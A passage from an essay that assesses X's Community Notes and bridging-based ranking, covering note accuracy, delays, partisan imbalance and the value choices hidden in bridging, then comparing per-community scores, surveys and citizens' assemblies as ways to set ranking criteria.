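The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate. In a *JAMA* study, Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) judged about 97% of 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines are an easier subject than most, because raters can look up the answer in medical sources. A note about a politician's motives would be much harder to check.

In support of Birdwatch, Ovadya cites an early finding by Jennifer Allen, Martel and Rand, in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2021), that notes got higher helpfulness ratings when more of the raters shared the writer's politics. But this shows raters favouring their own side, which is the problem that bridging is meant to correct, so it isn't evidence that bridging succeeds.

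Speed and coverage are poor. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, reported in July 2025 that more than 90% of 1.7 million notes had never reached the public. Some of those were bad notes or duplicates, so the figure overstates the failure. The average time from writing to publication fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025, but most posts attract attention for far less time than that.

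In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which somebody had written an accurate note. X did not display the note on 209 of them, or 74%. Raters are most divided over elections, so a system that requires agreement will tend not to show notes on the subjects where people most want them.

Notes lose most of their effect when they appear late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues found that a published note cut later reposts by almost half, but cut reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, because most of the reposting had happened before the note appeared. X has let AI programs propose notes since 2025. That speeds up the writing, but the notes still need ratings from people on different sides, and most don't get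 past that stage.

Bridging doesn't guarantee equal results for the two sides either. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that X's Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Critics of NewsGuard describe a similar imbalance in its ratings, but this one is harder to blame on a liberal panel of experts, because a note usually needs some support from raters who lean to the right.

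### Whether bridging avoids choosing values

Bridging is appealing because it seems to let the public's own agreement decide what good content is. Ovadya calls neutrality in ranking a mirage, but he says the "most neutral" option would probably require some bridging to offset the pull towards division. This assumes that division is a distortion to correct. People who think their opponents deserve to be shunned would see a system that rewards mutual understanding as taking a side.

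Bridging requires at least four choices, and the most important is which divide to bridge. The core Community Notes model places everyone on a single line that follows whichever split best explains the ratings, and ignores other splits. Most people in both parties would probably approve of the earlier comment about the woman shopping in her wheelchair, so it would count as bridging. Wheelchair users' objection to the comment would hardly affect its score, because they are a small group and their objection doesn't follow party lines.

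Somebody also decides who takes part and what score a note needs to be shown. Community Notes relies on volunteers, who have more time and stronger opinions than most people. If the required score had been 0.45 instead of 0.40, the third note in the example would have stayed hidden.

Finally, approval is itself a standard. A "helpful" rating is at least close to what one wants from a fact-check, but it may not be the right measure for a feed. Ovadya acknowledges that bridging could favour frivolous content over information people need. For example, supporters of both parties may like a story about a rescued otter but dislike an analysis showing that their own party's tax plan doesn't add up.

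This last problem affects both unpopular truths and minority causes. In 1961, activists called the Freedom Riders rode buses into the American South to challenge racial segregation. In a Gallup poll that year, 61% of Americans who had heard of them disapproved of their actions and 22% approved. Both parties must have contained many who disapproved, so a post supporting the Riders would probably have done badly on bridging. Ovadya cites a similar criticism by Austin Clyde, who warned that systems designed to reduce polarization could hurt democracy. Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism, and answers that researchers need to learn to tell constructive from destructive conflict and that a democratic process should set the goals.

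Even under this reply, the main point holds, because a democratic process that sets the goals is choosing values. But bridging can still be defended. Engagement ranking is a fair comparison, and it might have served the Freedom Riders' enemies just as well. The damage also depends heavily on what happens to content that fails to bridge. When X doesn't publish a note, the post stays where it was and nobody loses an audience, whereas a feed that ranks by bridging alone moves everything that fails lower. A platform could instead give a bridging score a modest weight, or use it only to break ties.

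### Scores for each community

A single bridging score represents the public as one group with one divide. In *Prosocial Media* (2025), Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, including Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, propose scores that vary by community. A community can be a group that people have joined or a cluster of people that software identifies by their shared attitudes. People can belong to several communities, each with its own divisions.

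A post can serve a community in two ways. It bridges if people across the community's internal divisions agree with it, and it balances if it helps give those divisions fair representation. The distinction comes from the Hutchins Commission, which reported on the American press in 1947. In the researchers' summary, the commission held that news is what a diverse society can agree on, and that opinion that divides the society should get balanced coverage. The platform would label each post with the communities for which it bridges or balances.

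Suppose 90% of local patients and 60% of the hospital's staff approve of the daughter's angry post about her mother's hospital, but nationally 70% of opposition supporters and only 25% of government supporters do. If a score is the approval of the less favourable side, the post gets 0.60 in the town and 0.25 in the country. With only a national score, the platform would rank the post low even in the town. With separate scores, it could rank the post high for people in the town, who can go to the board meeting, and tell everyone else that the post has wide local support but divides the parties nationally.

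Such labels might also correct a common mistake. Weyl and colleagues argue that people who see a viral post tend to assume most others agree with it, when it may reflect the views of a narrow group. Learning who accepts a claim would help readers judge it, without anyone having to rule on its quality. A label might have the opposite effect on committed partisans, who could take "divides the parties" as a signal to pick a side. An experiment could test which effect is larger.

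Separate scores show the views of small groups, which a single score hides. In the wheelchair example, disabled people's ratings of the comment would get their own score. But the platform then has to decide which communities to recognise. Weyl and colleagues want every relevant community to get a fair share of attention, and "relevant" and "fair" are both thick concepts. Most groups would welcome recognition, but some people won't want software to infer from their ratings that they belong to a religious or sexual minority, let alone print the group's name on posts.

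The business model would let citizens and communities pay subscriptions to increase the weight of the content they value. The platform would depend less on advertising, and the money would come from people who care about the feed. But a rich church or company could buy more influence than a poor tenants' group. Weyl and colleagues propose subsidies for underserved communities, so someone would have to decide which communities qualify and how much they receive.

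### Comparing the procedures

| | Representative survey | Citizens' assembly | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is represented | A cross-section of the public, with few members of any small group | A much smaller cross-section, limited to people who can spare the time | Volunteers, sorted along the main divide among them |
| What participants know | A headline and a short definition | Briefings, expert answers and one another's reasons | The item itself, and whatever they look up |
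| Cost | Moderate, but repeated as the news changes | High, so only for occasional decisions | Low for each item |
| Binding force | None until the owner gives the score a weight | None unless the owner promises it | Immediate, but the owner can change the rule |

Cost largely determines what each procedure can be used for. The French climate convention cost more than €5 million for 150 members, which is far too much for rating posts but little compared with what a large platform spends. An assembly therefore suits questions that come up once every year or two, such as what the criterion should be and how much weight it should have relative to engagement. It could also make the decisions that bridging leaves to engineers, including which divides to bridge and how high to set the threshold. Volunteers could then apply the assembly's answers when rating individual posts, and a survey every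 few months could show whether the wider public, who heard none of the briefings, finds the result acceptable.

Learning about an issue can make the members of an assembly less representative. After several days of evidence, they know more than the people they were chosen to resemble and may no longer agree with them. Stanford's forums have control groups, so researchers can measure this difference. If deliberation changes members' views a great deal, a platform has better reason to trust the assembly's judgement, but it also has more to explain to people who didn't take part.

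The table's row on binding force is bleak, but a company could easily improve it. The Korean government's promise worked because it covered one clear question and came before the citizens met. A platform could likewise announce that an assembly will set the weight of a constructiveness score anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and that the company will use that weight for a year. If the company waits to see the number before saying whether it will comply, the assembly is only advisory.
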